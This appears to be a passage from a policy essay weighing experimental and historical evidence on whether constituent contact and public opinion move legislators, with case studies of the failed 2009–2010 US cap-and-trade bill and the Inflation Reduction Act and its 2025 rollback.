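Staff who relied more on business and conservative groups than on unions and other mass-membership groups also made larger errors in estimating public opinion, as did staff whose member got a larger share of campaign money from the industry concerned. Estimates were more accurate where unions were strong. But nearly all the business groups in the survey leaned conservative and the mass-membership groups leaned liberal, so Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues could not separate the effect of hearing from business from the effect of hearing from conservatives. Staff may also choose groups that already share their view of public opinion.

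The survey also included two experiments designed to get closer to cause and effect. The first was a list experiment, a way of asking about something people may not want to admit. Half of the staff saw a list of four kinds of people, such as a business representative or a colleague from the other party, and said how many, but not which, had given them a new perspective on a policy in the past year. The other half saw the same list with a fifth item, a group that had contributed to their member's campaign. The average was 2.84 for the shorter list and 3.30 for the longer one, which implies that about 45% of staff had gained a new perspective from a donor group. This evidence is weak (standard error 0.27, p = 0.098), and it concerns staff members' opinions about policy, not their estimates of what voters think.

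In the second, more relevant experiment, staff imagined that their office had received letters about a bill, and the researchers varied who had written them. Staff were more likely to think the letters represented their constituents' views when they came from a company's employees than when they came from ordinary constituents. A firm that organises its workers to write can therefore change what an office believes the public wants.

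### A poll before a vote

In the summer of 2008, New Mexico's legislature met in a special session to consider the governor's spending proposals. For *Can Learning Constituency Opinion Affect How Legislators Vote?* (2011), Butler and Nickerson surveyed 10,690 New Mexicans about the proposals and sent a randomly chosen half of the legislators the results for their own districts. The legislators who were sent results were much more likely than the others to vote in line with their constituents.

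The sample comes to about 150 people for each House district, enough to identify a clear majority but not a narrow one. A greater limitation is that New Mexico has only 112 legislators, so a few unusual votes could change the estimate noticeably. In *Information Spillovers*, Alexander Coppock (2016) withdrew the conclusion of his earlier reanalysis that legislators had passed the information on to colleagues with similar politics. Such sharing would have extended the poll's influence to legislators who never received it and made its total effect nearly twice as large as Butler and Nickerson thought. Coppock had found a coding error that made all legislators equally close ideologically. The error does not affect Butler and Nickerson's own estimate.

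Butler and Nickerson think the legislators wanted to vote with their districts but had not known what their constituents wanted. Some legislators may instead have taken their constituents' views as a sign of the spending plan's merits, but the first explanation is simpler, since a district poll contains no argument about whether the plan is a good idea.

### Calls and e-mails from constituents

In 2011 a coalition of Michigan health groups was campaigning for a bill requiring every public school to adopt an anti-bullying policy. *Constituent contacts can influence how legislators vote* (Bergan 2015) describes an experiment that Bergan and Rick Cole built into the campaign. They randomly assigned state legislators to receive either no calls or a target of 22, 33 or 65 calls. A consulting firm phoned constituents, read them a short description of the bill, and put those who agreed to help through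 to their legislator's office. The script asked callers only to give their name and urge support for the bill, so the legislators probably heard little argument about bullying.

Legislators assigned to receive calls were 11 to 12 percentage points more likely to vote for the bill. Michigan has 148 state legislators, so an effect of that size on all of them would add about 18 votes across the two chambers.

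The effect was about the same for 22 calls as for 65. Bergan suggests that state legislators hear from constituents so rarely that a handful of calls is enough. He also detected no difference between legislators in safe and competitive seats. That is a little surprising if legislators changed their votes because they feared losing office, although an experiment of this size could easily miss one.

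An earlier experiment by Bergan in New Hampshire produced a larger effect with fewer messages. *Writing your representatives*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, reports that an average of three e-mails per legislator raised support for a bill by 20 points. Each New Hampshire legislator represents only about 3,000 people. Members of Congress represent far more, and their offices were already receiving 1,000 to 1,500 messages a week in 2013. The post scales the two experiments up by population, adds a guess about how much more attention Congress attracts, and estimates that 19,000 messages would give a 1% chance of changing the outcome of a vote there. Two experiments on one state bill each are weak evidence for that figure, but the difference in scale makes it unlikely that 22 calls would have the same effect in Washington.

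The same post describes four experiments by Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer (2024), in which professional lobbyists met state legislators to make their case. The meetings had no significant effect on the legislators' positions. This counts against the view that persuasion is the more reliable route, since short calls from voters did influence legislators. However, only three lobbyists took part, and they met each legislator only once or twice, so the experiments did not test the repeated approaches that Segerie recommends.

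### An offer that most legislators ignored

Kalla and Porter (2020), in *Correcting Bias in Perceptions of Public Opinion Among American Elected Officials*, ran two field experiments with a much larger group. They invited 2,346 sitting legislators to use an online dashboard that showed opinion in their districts, based on a large 2016 survey. Despite extensive efforts to reach them, only 11% opened the data in the first experiment and 2.3% in the second. Those who did were no better afterwards at estimating what their constituents thought.

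Kalla (2018) concluded in his dissertation, *Understanding and Reducing Bias among Political and Social Elites*, that most state legislators do not care about learning public opinion. The 11% opening rate does not support so strong a conclusion. It is close to the 9.6% response rate among congressional staff in Hertel-Fernandez's survey, and busy offices may ignore most unsolicited messages from academics. The same offices can still take voters seriously. In interviews with Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues, congressional staff said they log every call, letter and e-mail, count the messages for and against each bill, and often use the totals when advising their member how to vote.

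It is harder to explain why the legislators who looked at the data learned nothing from it. Kalla and Porter suggest that officials may resist factual information. The legislators may also have trusted their own sense of the district more than a statistical model's estimate, or looked briefly and forgotten the numbers. So few legislators opened the dashboard that the experiments could also have missed a modest improvement.

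### Why the results differ

The findings differ partly because Butler and Nickerson sent each legislator the poll results, while Kalla and Porter's legislators had to look for them. If a district poll changed the votes of 30 in every 100 legislators who read it, the average effect across everyone invited would be 30 percentage points if all of them read it, 3.3 points if 11% did, and 0.7 points if 2.3% did. Researchers would struggle to distinguish an effect of 0.7 points from zero.

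Timing also matters. The New Mexico poll covered proposals that legislators were about to vote on, so they could act on the results immediately. The dashboard gave general information about opinion on several policies. A legislator with no vote coming up has little reason to study that information and may have forgotten it by the time a bill arrives. In *Elite Political Ignorance*, Elmendorf and Wood reviewed the earlier research and wrote that informing legislators about their constituents' preferences changes how they vote. Kalla and Porter's experiments suggest that this is true only when legislators read the information and can use it.

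Officials sometimes respond when researchers directly correct their beliefs about voters. In the survey experiment reported in *Correcting Exaggerated Meta-Perceptions Reduces American Legislators’ Support for Undemocratic Practices* (2023), state legislators greatly overestimated how much the other party's voters supported undemocratic practices. Correcting this reduced the legislators' own support for such practices. But changing a survey answer is much less risky for legislators than changing a vote.

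A call from a constituent shows that somebody cares enough about an issue to pick up the phone, and perhaps to remember the vote. A poll measures how many people hold a view, but most of them may never think about it again. If the Michigan legislators had been treating the calls as a sample of their voters, 65 calls should have moved them more than 22. It seems more likely that they concluded from the first few calls that people were watching.

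This also means that a campaign can change votes without telling legislators the truth about public opinion. A consulting firm had recruited the Michigan callers to support one side. Any well-funded group can do the same, and Broockman and Skovron argue that politicians misjudge their districts because of this kind of unequal contact.

Neither successful experiment tested what happens when powerful opponents resist. Bergan warns that calls would probably have less effect on a publicised and polarising issue than on bullying, which had drawn little public attention and on which the parties had not taken clear positions. Some Republicans and at least one conservative Christian group opposed the bill, but no industry stood to lose money from it. Twenty-two phone calls might have achieved very little against opponents as determined as the company managers Culpepper describes.

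### Public comments on AI policy

Governments also ask the public directly for its views. In *Lost in Translation*, Aaronson and Moreno (2025) examined consultations on AI in Australia, Colombia and the United States for evidence that the governments had used the comments. Australia received the most comments (510), despite having the smallest population of the three. The United States received 326 and Colombia 73.

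The respondents were not representative of the public. In Colombia, academics sent more than half of the responses and civil society organisations sent 4%. In the United States, individuals made up 74% of respondents, but the consultation covered only the narrow question of whether developers should release the internal parameters of powerful models for anyone to download, and the government did little to publicise it beyond official notices and speeches in Washington. In Australia, individuals sent 36% of the published submissions. The consultation overlapped with the report of a royal commission on Robodebt, an automated scheme that had unlawfully demanded money from welfare recipients, and Aaronson and Moreno think the scandal may have made people more willing to take part.

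Colombia published its final AI roadmap six days after comments closed. The science ministry told the researchers that its technical team had analysed the comments and incorporated the relevant ones. However, the final roadmap kept the draft's structure and content and did not identify any changes. In the United States, a senior official said that the agency had "listened to concerns", but the agency's report did not explain how the comments had influenced it.

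Australia did more. It published an account of what people had said and how it intended to respond, and it set up a temporary expert group, which ran until September 2024, to help design safeguards for AI. Aaronson and Moreno accept that the comments influenced the decision to set up the group, but still conclude that none of the three governments was responsive. An advisory group puts a risk on the agenda but binds no one, so this result is at the lower end of the scale of policy effects.

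The comments had little visible effect, but this does not show that they had none, because the study had no comparison group and a ministry can use a comment without saying so. Still, the consultations lacked most of what made the Michigan calls work. Comments went to ministries and agencies instead of elected legislators, no vote was imminent, and an official who ignored them had no particular constituent to answer to.

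### Ignorance and indifference

These experiments count against the strong version of the campaigners' argument, at least for bills that attract little attention. Because legislators were assigned at random, those who received polls or calls started with the same beliefs, on average, as those who did not. The two groups then voted differently, although nobody had made much of a case to them on the merits. The evidence is not decisive, because the researchers did not record what each legislator believed beforehand, and neither a spending plan nor a bill on bullying requires officials to act on a danger they think is imaginary. The experiments also ended with the vote, so they cannot show whether unconvinced officials would enforce what they had been pushed into passing.

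The effect of telling officials what voters want depends on why they are ignoring the public. A member of Congress who is relaxed about AI may assume for that reason that constituents are too. A district poll just before a vote could then change the member's vote without changing their view of the risk. Another member may know that most constituents are worried but expect none of them to base their vote on it. A more accurate poll would give that member no new reason to act.

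## The US cap-and-trade bill of 2009 and 2010

The climate bill that failed in the US Senate in 2010 is probably the best-known case of public concern not leading to a law. Its sponsors, the Democratic congressmen Henry Waxman and Edward Markey, proposed a cap-and-trade system for greenhouse gases. In such a system, the government limits total emissions, lowers the limit over time, and issues permits that add up to the limit. Companies that can cut emissions cheaply do so and sell their spare permits to those that can't.

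Cap-and-trade had a good record and support in both parties. Congress had adopted emissions trading to reduce acid rain in 1990, under the Republican president George H. W. Bush, and the program cut pollution more, and at a lower cost, than forecasters expected. In 2008 both presidential candidates, Barack Obama and John McCain, supported some form of it for greenhouse gases. The political scientist Theda Skocpol (2013) writes in *Naming the Problem* that the bill's backers were confident when Obama took office with Democratic majorities in both chambers.

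In June 2009 the House passed the bill by 219 votes to 212. Forty-four Democrats voted against it, many of them from places that depend on coal or oil, and eight Republicans voted for it. The bill would have failed if those eight had voted no. In the Senate it needed 60 votes out of 100 to overcome a filibuster, a tactic that lets a minority prevent a vote. Groups of senators proposed a series of compromises, but none came close to 60 votes. In July 2010 the Democratic leader, Harry Reid, gave up without bringing any version to a floor vote. Congress did not pass a major climate law until 2022.

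### What the public wanted and what the deciders believed

Public concern had peaked two years before the House voted. In Gallup polls, the share of Americans who personally worried "a great deal" about global warming rose from 26% in March 2004 to 41% in March 2007. Drexel University's *Study Predicts Public Opinion on Climate Change* gives a figure of 28% for 2010. In surveys by Yale and George Mason universities, the share of Americans who thought global warming was happening fell from 71% in autumn 2008 to 57% in January 2010.

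Public attention to the issue was low throughout. In January 2009 the Pew Research Center asked which of 20 issues should be top priorities for the president and Congress, and global warming came last. A month before the House vote, only 24% of Americans told the pollster Rasmussen that they understood what "cap and trade" meant.

Decision-makers were split. Obama named climate legislation as one of his main reforms and included expected permit revenue in his first budget, and most Democrats in Congress supported the bill. By the mid-2000s, Republican legislators were voting against the position of the League of Conservation Voters, an environmental group that scores members of Congress, nearly 90% of the time. But some Republicans had taken the danger seriously. McCain had co-sponsored cap-and-trade bills in 2003 and 2005, and six Republican senators voted for the first.

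The bill is therefore a poor test of the strong version of the campaigners' argument. A mostly convinced majority faced a minority large enough to block the bill, and few voters cared enough to punish the minority for doing so. The argument predicts failure under those conditions, but so does Culpepper's theory of quiet politics, which does not depend on whether officials believe in a risk. Choosing between the two explanations depends on why the Senate votes were missing.

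### Too little persuasion or too little pressure

Skocpol puts much of the blame on the campaign's strategy. In 2007 the heads of more than two dozen large companies and several environmental groups launched the U.S. Climate Action Partnership (USCAP). They negotiated a detailed blueprint for a bill, then lobbied Congress to pass it, assuming that business support would bring Republican votes.

In her view, the companies had the stronger bargaining position. A company could negotiate favourable terms within USCAP while its trade association fought the bill. The environmental groups had no such alternative and needed an agreement more than the companies did, so they kept making concessions, for example on how many permits polluters would get for free.

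The campaign also spent heavily on reaching the public. Al Gore's Alliance for Climate Protection had $80–100 million a year, and Clean Energy Works spent about $50 million on advertising and sent about 200 organisers to 28 states. But most of the outreach money went on advertisements about green jobs and energy independence, which did not explain what the bill would do for an ordinary household. Opponents, by contrast, told families that the bill would cost them up to $3,100 a year.

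Skocpol compares this with health reform, which the same Congress passed in March 2010 during the same recession. A coalition called Health Care for America Now raised $47 million and used it to link unions, consumer groups and community groups across dozens of states, starting well before Obama took office. When the Democrats lost their 60th Senate vote in January 2010, many were tempted to abandon the reform, but the coalition's local groups pressed them to finish it. The climate campaign had no equivalent network when its bill stalled.

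Skocpol's diagnosis weakens the campaigners' case for citing climate change as a reason to convince elites first. Her account of the campaign for the bill, which is the most detailed, is that it relied too much on elites and that the bill failed because voters applied too little pressure. She does not think that better persuasion of officials would have saved the bill. The environmental groups had spent years on persuasion, and one of their leaders told her that they had assumed "if you just realized the truths I know, you would agree".

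However, two campaigns are too few to isolate the effect of strategy. Health reform needed only Democratic votes, while the climate bill needed Republican ones because so many coal- and oil-state Democrats opposed it. A network like the health coalition could have pressed wavering Democrats, but it would have had little influence over Republicans who answered to conservative primary voters. The health bill also offered people a concrete benefit, insurance they could not otherwise afford. The Washington insiders Skocpol interviewed dismissed the coalition's role, so her claim that it was crucial is partly inference. She accepts that the 60-vote rule and the regional split among Democrats made failure unsurprising.

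Most of the voter pressure on Congress came from the bill's opponents. The Tea Party, a conservative protest movement, began in February 2009 and grew to about 900 local groups, with help from Fox News and well-funded organisations such as Americans for Prosperity. In August 2009, its members confronted Democratic legislators about health reform and the climate bill at public meetings. In 2010, conservative voters and donors replaced several established Republicans in primary elections. McCain, who faced a challenge from a talk-radio host, stopped supporting climate bills.

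Another Republican, Representative Fred Upton of Michigan, had suggested that climate change was a serious problem, but he renounced those statements while he was in line to chair the House energy committee. His private views are uncertain, but the timing suggests that he gave up a stated belief to advance his career. This is the reverse of compliance without persuasion, since officials who had accepted a risk declined to act on it because acting would have lost them votes or office. If voters can stop officials from acting on their beliefs, they can presumably also push officials to adopt measures those officials don't believe in. A committed minority that votes in primaries may be better able to do this than a much larger public that is only mildly worried.

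The Tea Party can't explain the whole Republican retreat. Mitt Romney, who had been open to cap and trade as governor of Massachusetts, was already attacking it in the 2008 primaries. Grist's *What Theda Skocpol gets right about the cap-and-trade fight*, a reply to Skocpol, agrees with her that the radicalisation of the conservative movement was the root cause of the failure, and adds that many others besides the environmental groups failed to foresee it. If by 2009 Republican senators could no longer be won over, a better-organised climate movement might have lost as well.

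### The recession

Many environmentalists blame the bill's failure on the financial crisis of 2008. Hard times seem to make people less willing to accept that humans are changing the climate. *The impact of unemployment and economic risk perceptions on attitudes* (2017), which uses polls from 2006 to 2014, reports that exposure to economic risk made both Democrats and Republicans more likely to deny human-caused climate change. The bill's opponents, who called it "cap and tax", could also argue against it more easily when people feared for their jobs.

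The recession probably made 60 Senate votes harder to find, but worry about climate change had started falling in 2007, before the crash. The House passed the bill during the recession, and health reform became law before the economy had recovered. Nobody can say whether the climate bill would have won 60 votes in a stronger economy.

### Lobbying by companies

Companies spent more than $700 million lobbying for or against the bill, according to the University of Chicago's *Waxman–Markey Lobbying Spending and Change in Firm Value*. In 2019, the economists Kyle Meng and Ashwin Rode estimated how this lobbying affected the bill's chances of passing. They first had to work out which companies expected to gain from the bill and which expected to lose, since companies do not always say so honestly.

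emLab's *Political lobbying and climate policy* outlines their method. In 2009 and 2010 people could bet on whether the bill would pass, and the prices of these bets gave a running estimate of its chances. Meng and Rode checked whether each company's shares rose or fell when the odds improved. Suppose the odds rise by ten percentage points and a steelmaker's shares fall by 0.5% for no other reason. Investors then seem to think that certain passage, compared with certain failure, would reduce the company's value by about 5%. Meng and Rode combined these estimates with lobbying records and a game-theoretic model of how companies on each side respond to one another.

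The expected winners spent more, but the expected losers lobbied more effectively. According to EPIC, the university's energy policy institute, lobbying reduced the bill's chance of passing from 55% to 42%. Meng and Rode estimate that this 13-point drop caused $60 billion in expected climate damage, which implies that passing the bill would have prevented about $460 billion in damage.

The 13-point estimate depends on the model and on traders having judged the odds well. Even if the estimate is right, lobbying was only part of the explanation, since the bill would still have had a 45% chance of failing without lobbying. The estimate also covers lobbying by companies but not the longer effort to cast doubt on the science. Skocpol cites a count of 141 books published between 1972 and 2005 that were sceptical of environmental problems, 130 of which had ties to conservative think tanks.

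In Meng and Rode's account, extra lobbying brings diminishing returns. According to emLab, they suggest that a government could improve a bill's chances by choosing carefully which companies receive free permits. But Skocpol sees free permits as a sign of how much leverage the environmental groups had lost. Both views could be right if the groups gave permits to the wrong companies or got no votes in return.

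Two other political scientists, Leah Stokes and Matto Mildenberger, also emphasise organised interests. In *Carbon Captured* (2020), Mildenberger argues that polluting industries influence both sides of politics, through business associations on the right and industrial unions on the left. The 44 Democrats who voted against Waxman–Markey fit this pattern. In *Short Circuiting Policy* (2020), Stokes describes how electricity utilities and fossil fuel companies weakened clean-energy laws in American states after they had passed. On this view, convincing officials that the danger is real would not be enough to pass a strong law or preserve it, because the companies that stand to lose would keep fighting it.

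### Whether voters follow politicians

Politicians can respond to public concern or ignore it, but they can also shape it, because voters take cues from elites. If those cues largely determine what people worry about, elites who are not convinced of a risk can reduce the public concern that is supposed to influence them.

The standard account of how people form political opinions is John Zaller's *The Nature and Origins of Mass Opinion* (1992). In his model, a message changes someone's opinion only if they receive and accept it, so the chance of a change is P(receive) × P(accept, having received). People who follow politics receive more messages, but they also know which side each message comes from and tend to reject those from the other side. People answer poll questions with whichever of their accepted ideas come to mind first.

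Suppose an attentive Republican hears 80% of politicians' messages about the climate, and accepts 70% of those from Republicans but only 10% of those from Democrats. Each Republican message then has a 56% chance of being heard and accepted, and each Democratic one an 8% chance. An inattentive Republican who hears only 10% of the messages can accept at most 10% from either side. The model therefore predicts that when party leaders disagree, attentive voters will divide along party lines while inattentive ones change little. When the leaders agree, attentive voters of both parties should move in the same direction.

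Members of Congress divided over the environment before voters did. The gap between the parties' average scores from the League of Conservation Voters grew from 29 points in 1990 to 63.5 in 2000. Among voters, the party gap on whether the government spent too little on the environment stayed at roughly 10 to 15 points from the mid-1990s until 2006. Voters later divided too, and the Breakthrough Institute cites Gallup figures in which the party gap in worrying a great deal about climate change grew from 14 points in 2000 to 49 in 2017. The survey questions differ, so the comparison is rough, but the order of events fits Zaller's model.

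Tesler (2017), in *Elite Domination of Public Doubts About Climate Change (Not Evolution)*, found that how much political news conservatives took in was perhaps the strongest predictor of their doubts about climate change but had no influence on their doubts about evolution. This difference helps to rule out a general distrust of science as the explanation for their climate doubts. Tesler concludes that conservatives doubt global warming largely because of what political elites tell them.

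### Tracking concern over time

*Shifting public opinion on climate change* (Brulle, Carmichael and Jenkins, 2012), the best-known attempt to measure what drives concern, combined 74 American surveys from 2002 to 2010. Live Science's *Popular Opinion on Climate Change Traced to Political Elites* gives the number of respondents as 84,086. Pollsters word their questions differently, so instead of simply averaging the answers, the study used the political scientist James Stimson's method, which compares answers to each question only with earlier answers to the same question. If worry rises from 40% to 44% on one question and from 60% to 66% on another, both have risen by a tenth, so the index also rises by a tenth.

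They then tested whether the index moved with extreme weather, scientific information, media coverage, campaigning, or signals from politicians, and also allowed for the economy and American war casualties. Politicians' signals and the economy had the largest effects. Concern fell when Republicans in Congress voted and argued against environmental bills, and rose when Democrats spoke about the danger. Extreme weather had no effect and scientific information had very little. Media coverage also affected concern, but it mostly followed politicians' actions and the state of the economy.

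*Partisan Battles and Shifting Public Opinion on Climate Change* (Brulle and Jenkins, 2012), a summary of the work by two of the researchers, describes statements by party figures as the largest single influence on public concern. It reports that Gore's film *An Inconvenient Truth*, released in 2006, strongly raised concern for about a year. Republicans began attacking the science in 2007, and concern declined. It rose briefly as the House took up the bill in 2009, then dropped again when conservatives campaigned against the bill in the second half of the year.

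Skocpol thinks television commentators helped turn opinion in 2007. She draws on research by Frederick Mayer, who read transcripts of American news programmes. On 2 February 2007 Fox News carried a straightforward report on the United Nations climate panel's new findings, but by that evening it featured scientists who said the panel had distorted the science for political reasons. Fox ran 190 stories about climate change that year, up from 39 in 2006, and scepticism rose most among Republicans. Mayer cannot fully separate Fox's influence on its viewers from its efforts to please them.

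The 2012 study's findings are uncertain because it covers only 36 quarters, which is very little data for separating so many influences. It also measures opinion and political statements within the same quarter, so the data would look much the same if Republicans attacked climate bills more often because they saw that concern was falling.

The researchers also ran a version that included the previous quarter's level of concern, which tests whether political statements help to predict concern once that level is known. None of the influences remained statistically significant. Brulle and colleagues set this version aside, arguing that such a control can hide real effects when the other factors follow trends. They may be right, but the result could also mean that concern mostly carried over from one quarter to the next and politicians changed it little.

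Carmichael and Brulle later extended the series to the end of 2013, 52 quarters in all, and used a model in which politicians could affect concern both directly and through the media. Politicians' signals, campaigning and the economy mattered again. Weather, which had no effect in the first study, also had one in this study. They warn that the sample is still too small for firm conclusions about causes, and that their full model probably fits chance variation in the data as well as real patterns.

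### When a warning comes from the other party

Merkley and Stecula (2020), in *Party Cues in the News*, give a different explanation for Republican doubts. They used nearly 200 polls to measure scepticism about climate science, quarterly from 2001 to 2014 and yearly from 1986, and compared it with an automated analysis of news coverage. Changes in scepticism were associated with messages from party leaders, especially Democrats. They argue that Republicans became more sceptical partly because prominent Democrats had taken up climate change as a cause.

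Merkley and Stecula also ran an experiment in which 3,000 Americans recruited online saw messages from party figures. This is better evidence about cause, because the result cannot come from politicians reacting to public opinion. But an experiment can exaggerate the effect because it makes sure people notice who is speaking. Skytte (2025), in *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues*, found that party signals in real news coverage barely changed most people's policy views. This suggests that a single report has little effect, but not whether the effects of such reports add up over years.

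Brulle and colleagues found that statements by Democrats raised concern. This is compatible with Merkley and Stecula's finding if Democrats and Republicans react differently. Suppose the two groups are the same size, and a speech by Gore makes 8% of Democrats more worried and 4% of Republicans less worried. Average concern rises, but the parties move further apart, which could make a bill less likely to pass if it needs Republican votes.

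If this research is broadly right, officials who dismiss a risk can hurt a policy both by obstructing it and by reducing the public concern that would have made obstruction politically risky. That supports the weak version of the campaigners' argument but complicates their strategy, because winning over prominent figures in only one party may increase doubt among the other party's voters. Hostile politicians cannot always keep concern down, however. The share of Americans who worried a great deal rose by 15 percentage points between 2004 and 2007, while a Republican was president and most Republicans in Congress opposed action.

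### Climate opinion in the states and other countries

Public opinion seems to have had more influence on climate policy outside Congress. Rebecca Bromley-Trujillo and John Poe (2020) found that public opinion helped to explain which American states adopted climate policies, and that the issue's salience was important. Lena Schaffer, Bianca Oehl and Thomas Bernauer (2022) found that governments in several rich democracies tended to adopt more climate policy when public demand for it was higher.

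These comparisons suggest that the bill failed in 2010 at least as much because of particular features of Congress, such as the 60-vote rule, as because of a general rule about how climate opinion affects policy. They do not test the strong version, because neither study recorded what officials believed. States with worried voters also tend to elect worried legislators. And if voters take their views from politicians, both opinion and policy may result from what a state's leaders think.

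Elections can change policy even if no sitting legislator changes their mind. Bombardini, Finan and colleagues (2025), in *Climate Politics in the United States*, projected how a warming climate and the growth of green jobs would affect voting up to 2050. They expect more people to vote Democratic, while both parties move slightly to the right on climate policy. Under the worst climate projections, the House would be only 9 percentage points more likely to pass a carbon-pricing bill in 2050 than in 2020.

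## US climate law made and unmade, 2022 to 2026

In August 2022, twelve years after Harry Reid gave up on cap-and-trade, Congress passed a large climate law. By the end of 2026, Congress had cut back much of that law, and the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had withdrawn the finding on which it had based its limits on greenhouse gases. Power had passed from Democrats, most of whom accepted the danger of climate change, to a Republican president who dismissed it. If public concern stayed level throughout, these events were a natural experiment in changing only the beliefs of the people in power. Policy followed those beliefs, which seems to favour the campaigners.

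### Whether concern stayed level

Gallup's *Climate Change Concern Near Its High Point in U.S* found that 44% of Americans worried "a great deal" about global warming in March 2026, close to the record of 46% in 2020. In April 2026, *Climate Change in the American Mind* (2026), from the Yale Program on Climate Change Communication and George Mason University, found that 66% were at least somewhat worried. That share was 70% in September 2021, which Zhang reported as a record for the news site Truthout. A third series, ecoAmerica's *American Climate Metrics Survey 2024* (2024), shows a slightly larger fall but ends before the repeal.

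| | 2017–2019 | 2020–2021 | 2023–2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Gallup: worry a great deal** | 45% (2017) | 46% (2020) | 39% (2023) | 44% |
| **Yale and George Mason: at least somewhat worried** | 69% (2018) | 70% (2021) | | 66% |
| **ecoAmerica: very or somewhat concerned** | 74% (2019) | | 67% (2024) | |

The Gallup and Yale polls each have a margin of error of three or four points, so the small changes in the table may be noise. The drop in the share who were "very worried" in the Yale series, from 35% in 2021 to 29% in 2026, is probably real, but it only returned the figure to its 2018 level. The share of Americans who heard about global warming in the media at least once a month fell further, from a peak of 57% to 39%.

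Worry rose among Democrats and fell among Republicans. Gallup found that an average of 49% of Democrats worried a great deal between 2009 and 2016, compared with 69% since 2017. The Republican average fell from 15% to 11% over the same periods, and in 2026 the share reached a new low of 6%. In a March 2026 Pew Research Center survey, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans supported more federal climate policy, as Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports.

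The premise therefore holds for the country as a whole, but not for the voters each party depends on. If each government listened only to its own party's voters, that could explain both the law and its repeal. Enns's comparison of strong Republicans with strong Democrats makes this a serious possibility.

Gallup's figures also resemble Wlezien and Soroka's thermostat model. Worry about global warming fell between 2020 and 2023, as Democrats passed their climate law, and recovered as Republicans dismantled it. In the year to March 2026, the share of Americans who thought the news exaggerated global warming dropped from 41% to 32%. Gallup suggests that the change in policy may explain this drop. If so, the public noticed the change and reacted against it, but that reaction had not yet altered policy.

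### The Inflation Reduction Act

The Inflation Reduction Act (IRA) of August 2022 covered medicine prices and corporate tax as well as climate. Official estimates put its climate and energy spending at a little under $400 billion over ten years. Most of the money came through the tax system. The Congressional Research Service's *IRA Tax Credit Repeal in the FY2025 Reconciliation Law* (2025) counts 20 tax credits that the IRA created or expanded. Companies could claim them for generating clean electricity, building power plants, making batteries and solar panels, producing hydrogen or storing carbon dioxide underground. People who bought an electric car could claim up to $7,500. Most of the credits had no overall limit, so the total cost depended on how many people and companies claimed them.

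Economists have usually preferred a carbon price, because it makes every polluter look for the cheapest way to cut emissions. But voters can see what it costs them. Burning a gallon of petrol releases about 8.9 kilograms of carbon dioxide, so a price of $50 a tonne would add about 44 cents to each gallon. Even in Washington State, which is strongly Democratic, voters rejected carbon taxes in 2016 and 2018. Taxpayers also pay for subsidies, but the cost does not appear at the pump, and the companies that receive the money have a reason to defend the policy.

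Senate procedure also favoured spending. Democrats held only 50 seats, too few to overcome a filibuster, so they used budget reconciliation, which needs only a simple majority but restricts a bill to measures that affect federal spending or revenue. Tax credits qualify, but an order to power companies to burn less coal generally does not. A carbon tax would also have qualified, so the procedure alone does not explain why the law did not include one.

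No Republican senator supported the bill, so every Democrat had a veto. Joe Manchin of West Virginia, a coal state that Trump had won by almost 39 points, used his repeatedly. He ruled out a carbon tax, blocked a plan to pay utilities for switching to clean power, and in December 2021 rejected a much larger bill that the House had passed. In July 2022 he agreed to a smaller one, which also required the government to offer more land and sea for oil and gas drilling. Kyrsten Sinema of Arizona then obtained changes to the tax provisions, and Vice President Kamala Harris broke the tie.

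In 2019 Manchin had written with the Republican senator Lisa Murkowski that climate change was real and that human activity was driving much of it, though in a 2010 campaign advertisement he had fired a rifle at a copy of the cap-and-trade bill. He seems to have accepted the risk but not thought it urgent enough to justify a rapid move away from coal and gas. He defended the 2022 deal mainly as a way to reduce inflation and secure energy supplies.

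The people who could have stopped the IRA had accepted at least that climate change was real, so its passage doesn't refute the strong version of the campaigners' argument. It also isn't good evidence that persuasion was enough, because Manchin's stated belief hardly changed between 2019 and 2022, while his position on the bill changed several times. What he could get in return seems to explain his vote better than his belief does.

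### What the youth climate movement contributed

In November 2018, a week after Democrats won the House, young activists from the Sunrise Movement occupied the office of Nancy Pelosi, who was about to become Speaker. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a newly elected congresswoman, joined them. They wanted a Green New Deal, a programme of public investment that would cut emissions quickly and create jobs. In February 2019, Ocasio-Cortez and Edward Markey, who had co-written the 2009 bill, introduced a non-binding resolution calling for one. When Republican leaders called a vote in the Senate, nobody voted in favour. Most Democrats voted "present" to avoid taking a side, and Manchin voted against.

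The movement had more success with the party's programme. Joe Biden's first climate plan as a presidential candidate, in June 2019, proposed spending $1.7 trillion over ten years, and Sunrise gave it a failing grade. After winning the nomination, he put Ocasio-Cortez and Sunrise's co-founder Varshini Prakash on a joint climate task force with supporters of his defeated rival, Bernie Sanders. In July 2020 Biden proposed spending $2 trillion over four years and making electricity carbon-free by 2035.

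The order of events suggests that the activists influenced Biden's plan, but he also had other reasons to change it. He needed Sanders's voters, and the pandemic recession had made large spending programmes more acceptable. Rival candidates, unions and policy researchers were also promoting green investment. Gallup found that national worry had already jumped by 2017, before the sit-in, so Sunrise did not create Democratic voters' concern.

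Democrats tried to pass a climate law in 2009 without a youth movement behind them, so they would probably have tried again in 2021 anyway. But in 2010 they passed health reform and let the climate bill die, while in 2022 the climate measures survived and Democrats dropped childcare and paid family leave. This is slight evidence that climate had moved up the party's agenda, though Manchin decided much of what survived, and Sunrise had no influence over him. At most, the evidence supports the claim that the youth movement affected the agenda of one party, which later won power by a narrow margin.

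### How Congress cut the credits

Republicans won the presidency and both chambers of Congress in November 2024. On 4 July 2025 Trump signed the One Big Beautiful Bill Act, a budget law that cut taxes and covered part of the cost by cutting the clean-energy credits. It also passed through reconciliation, with Vice President JD Vance breaking a 50–50 tie in the Senate.

Wind and solar power lost the most. Under the IRA, their credits would have started to phase out in 2032 or later. According to the law firm Foley & Lardner, new projects now generally have to be running by the end of 2027. Another firm, Holland & Knight (2025), describes an exception for projects that began construction within 12 months of the 2025 law's enactment. Other kinds of clean power can still qualify if construction begins by 2033. A solar farm that broke ground in August 2026 therefore has to be finished in about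 16 months to receive the credit, while a geothermal plant started on the same day does not face that deadline.

Buyers of electric cars lost their tax credit at the end of September 2025. The accounting firm EY (2025) lists a 2027 deadline for starting work on hydrogen plants and for selling subsidised wind components, but the manufacturing credit lasts longer for other products. Congress also added coal for steelmaking to the minerals that credit covers. Clifford Chance (2025) reports more generous terms for carbon storage and advanced nuclear power. Nuclear and geothermal companies kept many of their incentives, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Congress's "One Big Beautiful Bill" Will Shrink Renewable Energy Investments* (2025).

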